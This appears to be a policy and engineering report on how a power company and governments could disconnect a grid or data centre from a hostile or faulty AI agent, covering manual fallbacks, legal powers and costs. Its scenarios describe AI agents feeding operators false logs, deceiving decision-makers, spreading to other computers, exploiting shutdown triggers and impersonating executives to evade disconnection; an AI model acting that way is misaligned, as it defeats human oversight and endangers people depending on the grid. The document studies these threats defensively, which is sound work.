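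### Designing for a breach

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has developed a method that starts by assuming an intruder will get in. Its name is consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, and 1898 & Co.'s *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a consultancy's white paper, lists four phases. The example company might work through them like this:

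1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The company picks the outcomes it can least afford, such as an agent that keeps the tie-lines closed while it shuts down the plants.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Engineers trace everything those outcomes depend on, including the relays, the batteries and the telephone system.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** They put themselves in the intruder's position and work out what it would need to know and control.
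4. **Mitigations and protections.** They change the design so that the intruder can't cause the outcome even if it controls the software. For example, they could fit a lock that prevents a breaker from closing until someone releases it by hand.

Cyber-informed engineering is broader than the consequence-driven form and involves considering such attacks throughout a system's design and life. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives engineers questions to ask at each phase rather than a fixed procedure. The laboratory has also produced a workbook for substations.

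According to *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* (2025), another of the laboratory's reports, engineered controls act "at the physical and algorithmic levels". Physical controls are better against an AI because a mechanical stop on a valve or a lock on a disconnector has no settings to rewrite. An algorithm that rejects dangerous set-points is software, which an agent with enough access might alter.

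After the Ukrainian attack, the US Senate passed a bill in 2019 to study what Utility Dive called "low-tech redundancies" for automated grid systems, including analogue and non-digital controls. Congress made it law that December as part of the annual defence act. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and a working group to develop a national engineering strategy. The strategy exists, but the department doesn't appear to have published results from the pilot, so there is little public evidence on how well analogue backups would work in a modern grid or what they would cost.

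### Whether people can still do it by hand

Companies may be losing their manual backups just as they need them, because experienced switching staff are retiring, digital relays are replacing the old panels, and newer employees may never have run a substation without SCADA. CISA and its partners gave a similar warning about staff who come to rely on AI.

The best evidence comes from the 2017 study, in which FERC and the organisations that oversee US grid reliability asked eight grid operators how they would restart after a blackout without SCADA. All eight said they could restart, though more slowly and with many more people in the field. Staff at the substations would read the meters and report by telephone or radio. In some control rooms, assistants would stick coloured pins in paper diagrams to show which breakers were open.

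The operators also described weak points. Most expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Satellite phones might lack capacity and add a delay to every conversation. Some planned to send line workers and construction staff, who don't normally take readings, to do so. Most of the eight had trained for a loss of SCADA in normal operation but had left it out of their restoration exercises.

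These answers probably make the industry look better prepared than it is. FERC deliberately chose operators with a reputation for competence, many of whom had been through blackouts or hurricanes. It relied on their plans and explanations rather than a live trial, and the study is nearly ten years old. Ukraine provided a live trial, but outages were common there, so its crews may have had more practice than most.

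Even the manual methods depend partly on computers. Some operators in the study planned to have technicians read the voltage from digital relays. If an AI had altered the relays, the technicians would phone false readings to the control room. A few simple meters wired directly to the measuring transformers would avoid this.

### Three crews and five substations

Suppose the example company can't trust SCADA and its neighbours can't open their ends of the tie-lines. Its three crews on duty each need 40 minutes to drive to a substation and 15 minutes to open the breakers, lock the disconnectors and report back. After 55 minutes, they have opened the tie-lines at three substations. Two of the crews then drive another 40 minutes to the remaining substations and finish after 110 minutes in total.

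The order of the visits matters because the power shifts to whichever lines are still closed. Suppose three of the substations have two tie-lines each and the other two have one each. If the crews start with the three larger sites, only two lines are left after 55 minutes, carrying an average of 450 MW. If they start with both small sites and one large one, four lines are left, carrying an average of 225 MW. The second plan makes it less likely that an overloaded line will trip and complete the island before the control room is ready.

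The company can shorten the wait by placing staff at the substations in advance.

| Arrangement | Three sites open after | All five open after |
|---|---|---|
| Three crews, 40-minute drives | 55 minutes | 110 minutes |
| The same, with traffic doubling the driving time | 95 minutes | 190 minutes |
| Crews already at three sites | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Crews already at all five sites | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
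| Hard-wired trip | About a second | About a second |

Staffing all five substations around the clock would take ten crews a day on 12-hour shifts, which is hard to justify except during an alert. Even 15 minutes is about as long as Booz Allen's models needed to get from the perimeter to the control network. Crews are therefore better suited to a threat the company notices early, or one that staff have already slowed by unplugging the agent's server.

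The wait does give the control room time to balance the area before the last lines open, as the Baltic operators did, but only if the plants' staff have switched to local control.

A hard-wired trip is much faster. It connects a switch in the control room to the trip coils through a circuit that does nothing else. Over such distances, engineers would probably use a dedicated pair of optical fibres with a simple device at each end instead of copper wire. They would have to keep the circuit separate from shared communications equipment, because an AI controlling that equipment could block the signal. They could also add a lockout relay, which keeps the breakers open until someone resets it at the substation.

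The new danger is that the trip may operate when it shouldn't. A wiring fault, a careless test or a person tricked into turning the switch could remove all 900 MW of imports at once. Load shedding would then disconnect customers who had been in no danger. Unwanted trips are a familiar problem in ordinary protection equipment. ReliabilityFirst, a regional US reliability body, reviews them every two years to help reduce them, and its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) is one of these reviews.

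The company could require two people to turn two switches together. This would make an accidental trip less likely, but it would add a part that could fail when the company needs it. Staff could instead leave the circuit unplugged at the substations until there was an alert, but then someone would have to drive out to connect it. Engineers can test the circuit on one tie-line at a time, which raises the average flow on the other seven from about 112 to 129 MW.

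A hard-wired trip is probably worth having only if the example company's load shedding works reliably and the company can't count on its neighbours. Otherwise, an agreement with the neighbours and regular crew drills would provide much of the benefit with less risk of the company causing an outage itself.

### A checklist for independence

The company can ask these questions about each method of opening its tie-lines. If any answer is "no", the AI might prevent or undo the cut, or the method might fail by itself.

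1. Can staff give the order with every computer in the control room switched off?
2. Does the order travel over telephones, radios or cables that share no equipment, log-in service or power supply with the control network?
3. Can it reach the trip coil without passing through a device that someone can reprogram remotely?
4. Will the breaker still open if its battery is flat? The substations in FERC's study typically had batteries designed to last at least eight hours.
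5. Can staff physically prevent the breaker from closing again?
6. Can they confirm that the line is open without using SCADA or a digital relay?
7. If an intruder steals the password for one substation, will the other four still be safe? CERT Polska found that companies often reuse the same passwords at many sites.
8. Are enough people with keys, printed instructions and recent practice available on a holiday night? The Ukrainian and Polish attacks both came in the last nine days of December.
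9. Have staff timed the whole procedure at all five substations with SCADA disconnected?
10. Could the grid withstand the cut if it happened by mistake on a day of high demand?

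## Who may order a disconnection, and how fast

Even if every switch works, someone has to decide to use it. How long that takes depends mostly on how far up the chain of command the decision has to go.

Relays act in fractions of a second because engineers already made the decision when they chose the settings. Control-room operators can act within minutes under standing authority, which means they don't have to ask permission. Executives usually need an hour or more, since someone has to reach them and explain the situation. Ministers take hours to days, and courts take days to weeks. Booz Allen's models needed about 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to the control network, so only relays and control rooms would be quick enough to stop an agent like that on its way in. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect people to have fewer chances to step in as AI takes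 over more of the work.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day from Texas to the New York area, roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals encrypted some of the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the pipeline's shutdown to the US Senate a month later.

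- **7 May, just before 5:00:** An employee finds the ransom note and tells a control-room supervisor, who orders a halt.
- **5:55:** Staff begin to shut the pipeline down.
- **6:10:** All 5,500 miles of it have stopped.
- **12 May, about 17:00:** Colonial begins to restart.
- **15 May:** Service is back to normal.

Colonial's pipeline would normally have carried about 13.6 million barrels between the shutdown and the restart. The company delivered nearly a million, partly by running some sections by hand, so customers received over 12 million fewer than usual. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, partly because of panic buying.

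The decision was quick because one company owned the whole pipeline, its supervisor could stop it without asking the chief executive, and the ransom note was unambiguous evidence of an attack. A set-point that is slightly too low is easier to miss.

Colonial found no sign that the criminals had reached its control network, but it couldn't rule this out at five in the morning. If it had had an isolation point it trusted, it might have cut off the office computers and kept pumping. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, mostly for being poorly prepared to run and restart the pipeline by hand.

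A grid company has a harder choice than a pipeline company. A stopped pipeline still holds its fuel, and filling stations have some in their tanks, but the example grid company would be short of power within a second of opening its tie-lines.

### Powers in the United States

US grid operators already have broad authority over equipment. Mandatory standards from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, require them to keep the grid reliable, either by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions. Power plants and local distributors must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. This authority applies whatever the cause of the problem, so it would cover an AI failure that threatened the grid. For example, a control room could order a plant to ignore the agent and keep its output at 500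 MW. Its authority to order a plant to unplug a supplier's server is much less clear, because the standards define an operating instruction as a command about the state or output of grid equipment.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department issue orders without a hearing or advance notice when electricity is short or when "other causes" create an emergency. In February 2021, the Texas grid operator applied for an order and received it the same day. The department has also read the section broadly. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the department ordered a utility in May 2025 to halt the planned retirement of a power plant.

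An AI failure would therefore probably count as an emergency, but the section doesn't expressly let the department order a disconnection. It authorises the department to require connections, generation and delivery of electricity. An order to generate could help an island by keeping a spare plant running. A lawyer might argue that control over deliveries includes stopping them, but a company that needed to disconnect within the hour couldn't rely on that argument.

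Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid. Orders last up to 15 days, and the president can extend them. The definition of a grid security emergency covers geomagnetic storms, physical attacks and a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts essential devices or networks. A faulty AI agent commits no malicious act, and no court appears to have considered whether a hostile agent acting without human direction does.

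The president's power over communications, in 47 U.S.C. 606, dates from before the internet. It lets the president close radio stations and other transmitting devices after proclaiming a national emergency, which an uncontrolled AI could plausibly justify. Closing wire facilities requires war or a threat of war, and this stricter condition covers most control traffic between substations and data centres because it runs over cables.

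Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that draw at least 75 MW, many of them data centres. Those that connect after 2025 must make it possible for the grid operator to have them cut off during emergency load shedding. When a shortage threatens, the operator can also tell large customers to reduce their demand or switch to their own generators. An AI failure would trigger these powers only if it caused a shortage of electricity, and a data centre that switched to its generators could keep running the AI.

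Texas acted mainly to protect the grid from its largest customers, and others share that concern. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) calls for ways to verify in advance how such customers will behave, and for "enforceable control and response mechanisms". According to Behr's *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (2026), NERC moved in March 2026 to draft standards for large AI computing centres and hoped to approve them by the end of the year.

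Montana's Right to Compute Act comes closest to the example company's situation, because it mentions infrastructure that AI controls. It requires a company that uses AI this way to have a risk management policy based on recognised standards, but it doesn't give any official the power to order a disconnection. Its main provision may even make such an order harder to issue, because the state must show a compelling reason for restricting the private use of computers.

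### Europe and Australia

The European Union's network code on emergency and restoration, a 2017 regulation, gives most of the authority to transmission operators. Each operator prepares a defence plan, and the power plants and distributors named in the plan must carry out its instructions without undue delay.

The code also requires an operator to coordinate with its neighbours before opening a line that affects other countries, and to make sure that the cut won't push the rest of the grid into an emergency. The operator may skip this step only in exceptional circumstances, when the grid is outside its safe limits and people or equipment are at risk. It then has 30 days to write a report explaining what it did.

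If the example company were in the EU and its eight tie-lines crossed a border, its control room could legally open them immediately if plants were already dropping out and lines were overloaded. If an agent were merely behaving suspiciously, the company would have to talk to its neighbours first. This rule protects the neighbours from a sudden surplus of 900 MW, but it also encourages waiting, and past accidental splits suggest that separating early works better. The code doesn't cover data links, which the company can cut under its own authority.

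Australia's government has the most explicit power to step in. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021 and 2024, the home affairs minister can authorise directions to the owner of a power grid, waterworks or other vital system. The minister can do this only if an incident is likely to seriously harm the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers a practical response. Before ordering the owner to act, the minister must also be satisfied that the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself.

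The last resort is to send in the Australian Signals Directorate, whose staff could work on the company's computers directly. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. This power is available only for a cyber security incident, which the act defines as involving unauthorised access, modification or impairment. An agent that broke into other machines would meet that definition, but one that misused credentials its owner had given it might not. In that case, the minister could probably still issue directions to the owner.

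### Britain's existing powers and its unfinished bill

British ministers could use several older laws. Under the Electricity Act 1989, the energy secretary can, after consulting an electricity company, order it to do or stop doing a particular thing. The order must protect electrical installations or lessen the effects of a civil emergency, which includes anything likely to disrupt the power supply. Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can have a telecommunications provider's service suspended for public safety or national security. Both laws apply whether a human or an AI caused the danger.

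The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further by allowing the government to make temporary emergency regulations on almost any subject. The government must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government didn't use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a minister would probably hesitate to use it over a misbehaving scheduling program.

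Parliament has spent more than a year on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), which would regulate data centres as essential services, among other changes. Part 4 would let ministers give directions in the interests of national security, according to Valerie Vaz MP's record of the Commons votes, also titled *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. When the government introduced the bill, it said that such a direction could require an organisation to isolate high-risk systems. A hostile AI in the power sector would probably justify this, but a fault at one regional company might not.

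Some politicians want a power that applies specifically to AI. Sobel (2026) proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In September, peers were still calling for an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), and ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). The government's amendment of 19 October was more modest. It aimed to find out how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further rules to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

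The bill isn't law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would give organisations 24 hours to make a first report of an incident and 72 hours for a fuller one. A minister who relied on those reports might first hear of the example company's agent a day after its control-room staff did.

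| Power | Who decides | Would an AI failure qualify? | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US operating instructions | Grid operator's control room | Yes, once it threatens the grid | Minutes |
| Section 202(c) | Energy Department | Probably, but orders mainly concern supplying power | Hours to a day |
| Section 215A | President, then energy secretary | Perhaps if hostile, probably not if faulty | Hours at best |
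| 47 U.S.C. 606 | President | Perhaps for radio; for cables only with war or a threat of war | Hours to days |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Grid operator | Only if it causes a power shortage | Minutes |
| Montana's act | The company itself | Covers AI control but gives no power to disconnect | None set |
| EU network code | Transmission operator | Yes, once people or equipment are at risk | Minutes; longer if neighbours must be consulted |
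| Australian directions | Home affairs minister | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | Hours to days |
| British powers in force | Ministers | Probably | Hours to days |
| British bill, Part 4 | Ministers | If it threatens national security | Not yet in force |

The times for ministers and presidents are estimates, since none of them has used these powers against an AI.

### Why the US could not quickly cut an AI's power

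Most of these laws protect the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University white paper, October 2026) examines whether US authorities could use the grid against an AI by cutting power to the computers it runs on. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and lawfully.

The paper arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most disruptive.

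| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
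| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

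Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the authorities might reach the sixth rung. The developer may refuse to act, or may be unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may fail to agree in time that they have lost control. An AI could cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would give the order, so the four might well occur together.

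Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a worldwide catastrophe, so the paper concentrates on a less extreme case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. The computers that must be stopped are in one identifiable place.

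The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent physically runs, legal and institutional uncertainty, and backup power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are many more possible sites and they are harder to notice. If the firms involved won't cooperate, the realistic route is through the courts, which would take time. Cutting the grid supply is "at best a weak backstop".

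Ordering the utility to disconnect a data centre would remove the site's demand from the grid but leave the AI running, because data centres are built to survive a loss of grid power. In two recent cases, on-site generators and batteries kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would therefore also have to stop the generators or wait for the fuel to run out.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The deadlines in US proposals suit a later inquiry better than an emergency. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a limit of seven days for notifying a federal department and 48 hours for the department to inform Congress about the most serious incidents.

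Cutting power will probably fail against an AI that can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order, and the paper doesn't claim that it would work in every case. The paper's main scenario is invented, and its analysis covers only US law. It is still a useful warning against plans that assume an AI can be stopped simply by cutting off its electricity.

### When the operator wants to disconnect

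Cutting a power company's control network off from an AI is legally much simpler than shutting down the AI's data centre, because the company normally wants to do it and needs no court order to unplug its own cable. If the company rents the AI from a supplier, it also doesn't have to find the data centre or stop its generators.

An operator that is willing to disconnect still needs to know that it won't face legal penalties for doing so. If it left neighbours without readings or customers without power because of a false alarm, regulators would ask why. An engineer who expects to take the blame may wait for more evidence before disconnecting.

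Section 215A shows how a government can ease that fear. A company that follows an emergency order doesn't violate federal reliability standards by doing so, and it can ask to recover substantial costs. This protection depends on the order, which could arrive hours too late. A company that disconnects on its own initiative needs similar protection from its regulator in advance, and a clause in its supplier contract that lets it cut the agent off without notice.

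Failing to agree in time is probably the most likely of the Brown paper's four reasons at a power company. The engineers may want to cut the link while the planning department, which relies on the agent, wants to wait for the supplier to investigate. False logs would prolong the argument, so the company should check the plants' own records against a copy of the agent's log that the agent can't access.

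Some operators may still be unwilling to disconnect, especially if their staff can no longer do the agent's work. Australia's test of whether an owner is "unwilling or unable" fits this case, though the minister would first have to learn about it.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger avoids both the argument and the delay. AI developers are moving toward such triggers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Stopping a healthy model by mistake would leave some users without a service for a while, whereas mistakenly disconnecting the tie-lines would cause a power shortage.

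Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, simulated a trigger of this kind in four linked microgrids where an attacker falsified the measurements. In each microgrid, a detector ran four statistical tests on the readings and raised an alarm when enough of them agreed. A trained AI controller took the detector's results into account when deciding whether to disconnect its microgrid from the others. A disconnected microgrid had to stay that way for at least four time steps, to keep it from switching back and forth.

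On the larger of two test networks, the controllers disconnected 4,649 times. Of these disconnections, 77.8% coincided with a real attack, and the other 22.2% (about 1,030) were precautionary. Peivand and Nosratabadi take this as evidence that the controllers were responding to attacks.

The figure is less impressive given how often attacks occurred. When no attack was under way, one had a 45% chance of starting at each step, and each attack lasted several steps. The detector raised an alarm in about 55% of the steps with an attack and 14.2% of those without, and about 94% of its alarms were correct. These numbers are consistent with attacks being under way about 79% of the time. In 1,000 steps, the detector would then raise about 437 correct alarms in the 790 steps with an attack and about 30 false ones in the 210 without.

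A breaker that opened at random would therefore have done so during an attack about 79% of the time, so the 77.8% is no better than chance. The estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over four microgrids, but a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Controllers that learned separately disconnected far less often, only 2,811 times, yet nearly the same share of those disconnections (76.6%) coincided with attacks.

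Real attacks are much rarer, so false alarms matter more. If the example company ran a similar detector once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, a false alarm rate of 14.2% would produce about 1,240 false alarms a year. The detector's 1.35% rate on the smaller test network would still produce about 118. If a real emergency came once in ten years, nearly every alarm would be false.

The company could require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, two detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1.35% would produce only one or two joint false alarms a year. But each detected only about 55% of attack steps, so they would agree on only about 30% of them. Checking for longer before acting would catch some of the missed attacks but slow the response.

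The simulation's results for the disconnection itself are more encouraging. When one microgrid disconnected, its neighbours' voltage stayed just within the permitted band and their operating costs rose by only 1.66%. But the microgrids supplied most of their own power, and all 4,649 events together left customers 2.97 MWh short. A single false trip of the example company's tie-lines would leave customers 900 MWh short in an hour, about 300 times as much.

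This difference suggests automating only the disconnections that cause little disruption. A trigger could block the conduit to the agent's server on one suspicious reading, because the company can schedule its plants without the agent for a few hours. The same reading should only alert staff that they may need to open the tie-lines. Ordinary relays would still open those lines automatically if the grids fell out of step.

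An AI that knows how a disconnection trigger works could exploit it, even if each disconnection causes little disruption. It could set off the trigger repeatedly until tired staff disabled it, or force a disconnection at a bad moment, for example to cut off outside help. The trigger should therefore run on equipment that the AI can't reach, and another AI shouldn't have the final say over the tie-lines.

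### What to settle in advance

Pre-authorisation means giving people permission in advance to act in an emergency, under conditions they can check quickly. Sobel's amendment is a useful model for parts of this. It would require secure channels for the minister's orders, regular exercises, and a report to Parliament within seven days. A company could ask the High Court to cancel or change certain measures and to award compensation. A data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before it could restart.

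Its trigger would be little use in a control room, though. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI has contributed to a compromise that poses a "catastrophic risk", and a night-shift supervisor can't judge that. The example company needs conditions that someone can confirm from a screen or a telephone call, and it should require stronger evidence for more disruptive cuts.

| Cut | Who may order it | Evidence | Target time |
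|---|---|---|---|
| Close the conduit to the agent's server | Automatic trigger or any operator | One set-point that is missing from the protected log | Seconds |
| Unplug the agent's server | Shift supervisor | The agent's orders continue, or it tries to reach another machine | 15 minutes |
| Cut all outside data links | Duty executive | Signs of the agent on a second machine, confirmed by two people | One hour |
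| Open the tie-lines as a precaution | Chief executive, after calling the neighbours | Staff can't stop the agent's orders and it controls several plants | Two hours |
| Open the tie-lines in an emergency | Shift supervisor | Plants are dropping out, or a neighbouring grid is collapsing | Immediately |

Each person needs a deputy. If the duty executive doesn't answer within ten minutes, the decision should pass to the shift supervisor, so that an AI can't delay the disconnection by blocking a phone call. The third row also needs a list of the links that stay open for safety, which the company's staged isolation plan should already contain.

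The plan has to cover how staff recognise a genuine order. An AI might imitate the chief executive's voice to order a disconnection or cancel one. This concern is realistic because AISI's agents invented several people to pressure a programmer. Staff can call back on a number from a printed list and ask for a code word that nobody has stored on a computer.

The neighbours and the regulator should approve the plan beforehand. The neighbours need to know how much warning they will get and which breakers they should open themselves. The regulator should decide who pays for the losses and state in writing that it won't penalise a company for a false alarm if staff followed the plan. Without that promise, a supervisor who has permission to disconnect may be afraid to use it.

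Cancelling a disconnection should be harder than ordering one. The supervisor can act alone to unplug the agent's server, but plugging it back in could require two people who have checked the evidence separately. The disconnection should also stay in place if the order authorizing it expires, because an order under section 215A can run out after 15 days, and an agent that knew this could wait until then.

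## Running isolated and what it costs

After a power company isolates itself, its staff have to keep the power on without the computers, suppliers and neighbouring grids they normally depend on. The company therefore needs to know beforehand how long they could do this and what each day would cost.

### What CI Fortify asks for

In the original Australian version of CI Fortify, published in October 2025, ASD asks operators to be able to run their vital systems for three months without the internet or any other outside network. In the US version, CISA sets a looser goal of "weeks to months". Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict, and that attackers will already have some access to the control network. The example company's agent would also already have some access.

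Both agencies ask operators to serve critical customers first during that time, and neither expects them to supply everyone. Energy companies have more freedom to prioritise customers than waterworks do. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said water systems aren't necessarily designed to favour particular customers, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. The example company could meet the goal with its own 5,100 MW while leaving 900 MW of non-critical demand unserved.

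ASD concedes that operators "may initially struggle" to isolate completely, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing. Most of the critics in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) are security vendors, not operators. One of them, James Winebrenner of Elisity, says most operators can't list the outside companies they depend on. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, expects many companies to refuse to pay for the spare equipment they would have to keep running on standby. His objection is more persuasive because he isn't selling a remedy, but neither he nor the vendors estimate the cost.

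### The daily work

ASD warns that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated work that relied on the severed connections. At the example company, dispatchers would phone the plants with their set-points. If each call takes three minutes, one dispatcher can reach 20 plants an hour, so each plant would get a new order at most once an hour. Staffing the five tie-line substations takes ten crews a day, so a long isolation would require 20 crews if everyone has as many days off as on.

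Some Danish utilities have briefly run isolated. Hackers attacked 22 utilities in May 2023, and several went into what they called island operation, according to doi.dk. These utilities disconnected their IT systems and ran their facilities manually, but stayed connected to the electricity grid. In the last wave of attacks, the targeted organisations could no longer monitor three remote sites and had to run them by hand, The Record reports. A few people with cars can manage three sites, but a regional grid would need many more people.

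Without market prices or a supplier's forecast, dispatchers could start from demand on the same day a week earlier and adjust it for the weather. Their errors would be larger than usual, and an electrical island has to cover them from its own reserves. It also has to keep running if it loses its largest plant. If that plant produces 500 MW, the company needs 500 MW of spare capacity already running, on top of the 900 MW that replaces its imports. The Baltic states have had to secure such reserves themselves since they left the Russian grid.

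Outside help would be scarce too. ASD expects operators to compete in a crisis for suppliers' engineers, incident responders and fuel. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its summary, *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience*, that operators may also have to do without remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools. TechInformed mentions licensing as another problem. A program that regularly checks its licence with the supplier's server may stop working during a long isolation, so operators should buy licences that work offline.

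Any file that staff carry across the gap could let an AI in or out. A software update might carry malicious code, but skipping it leaves known flaws in the system. If the AI is only outside, the company can probably delay most updates until shortly before reconnecting. If an AI is still inside, it could exploit those flaws during the isolation, and outside security firms could no longer monitor the network for signs of this.

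### Norsk Hydro's weeks on paper

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro is the best-documented industrial case of a sudden return to manual work. In the early hours of 19 March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of its computers. According to Microsoft, the company had 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants. Norsk Hydro shut down and isolated its IT systems, then ran what it could by hand.

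The effect varied greatly between divisions. The table combines Hydro's update (2019), published a week after the attack, with figures from Harbor Aluminum's *Extrusion production still down 50% at Hydro's Building Systems unit* (2019). Extrusion means pressing heated aluminium through a shaped opening to make parts such as window frames.

| Division | Output on 26 March | Output on 28 March |
|---|---|---|
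| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extrusion, three main units | 70–80% | 80–85% |
| Extrusion, building systems | Almost at a standstill | 40–50% |

Hydro's extrusion output was only about 50% in the first days, according to Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019). Workers didn't know what to make because the orders were on the locked computers. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* recounts that staff at one plant asked customers to text their orders, printed them using old computers from storage and had salespeople carry the paper to the factory floor. TIME reports that Hydro tracked its manufacturing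 and finances with pen and paper for about three weeks. Operations were largely back to normal by the end of June.

Norwegian rules required Hydro's hydropower plants to keep their systems separate from the company's other IT, and the attack didn't reach them, according to Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. A Belgian extrusion plant also carried on almost unaffected, because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. The example company could do the same and print each day's plant schedule and a list of telephone numbers.

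Most of the cost came early. Hydro estimated it at NOK 550–650 million for the first half of 2019, of which its second-quarter results attribute NOK 250–300 million to that quarter. That leaves NOK 300–350 million for the last 13 days of March, or about NOK 25 million a day, compared with about NOK 3 million a day in the second quarter. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* estimates NOK 650–750 million for the whole year, and a later Hydro summary puts the total at around NOK 800 million, about $90 million at the time. Insurance had covered NOK 220 million by the end of 2019.

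These figures include repairing the damage from the attack, so they overstate the cost of isolation alone. But many of Hydro's customers could wait for their aluminium, an advantage a grid company lacks. Hydro's daily cost also fell as it restored its computers, while a grid company that stayed disconnected as a precaution would have no such reduction until it reconnected.

### The cost of doing without the agent

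There appears to be no published estimate of what a utility would lose by switching off AI forecasting or dispatch, but a rough calculation for the example company gives an order of magnitude. If its forecasts get worse by 1% of demand and it needs another 60 MW of reserves at €20 per MW per hour, the reserves cost about €29,000 a day. If less efficient scheduling also adds 1% to a generating cost of €60 per MWh, running the plants at 5,100 MW costs another €73,000 a day.

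The total is about €100,000 a day. All the inputs are assumptions, and a grid with many wind and solar farms might lose several times as much because their output is harder to predict. Even then, disconnecting the agent would cost little compared with opening the tie-lines during a shortage.

### How to put a price on lost power

Economists measure the damage from a power cut by the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but didn't get. This cost is usually far higher than the price of electricity, because a factory without power loses its production and a shop loses its sales.

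Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) measured the value of lost load for most of Texas by survey. The consultancy's partner emailed customers and asked them about eight imaginary outages that differed in season, starting time, length and whether customers were warned. Households said how much they would pay to avoid each outage, and businesses estimated their losses. Brattle weighted the answers by how much electricity each group uses. The results, in dollars per MWh, are for an outage on a weekday afternoon without warning.

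| Customers | 1-hour outage | 4-hour outage | 8-hour outage | 16-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 3,964 | 2,039 | 1,407 | 1,091 |
| Small businesses | 666,907 | 253,454 | 195,591 | 239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | 22,721 | 8,064 | 6,507 | 9,463 |
| All customers | 35,685 | 13,340 | 10,435 | 13,581 |

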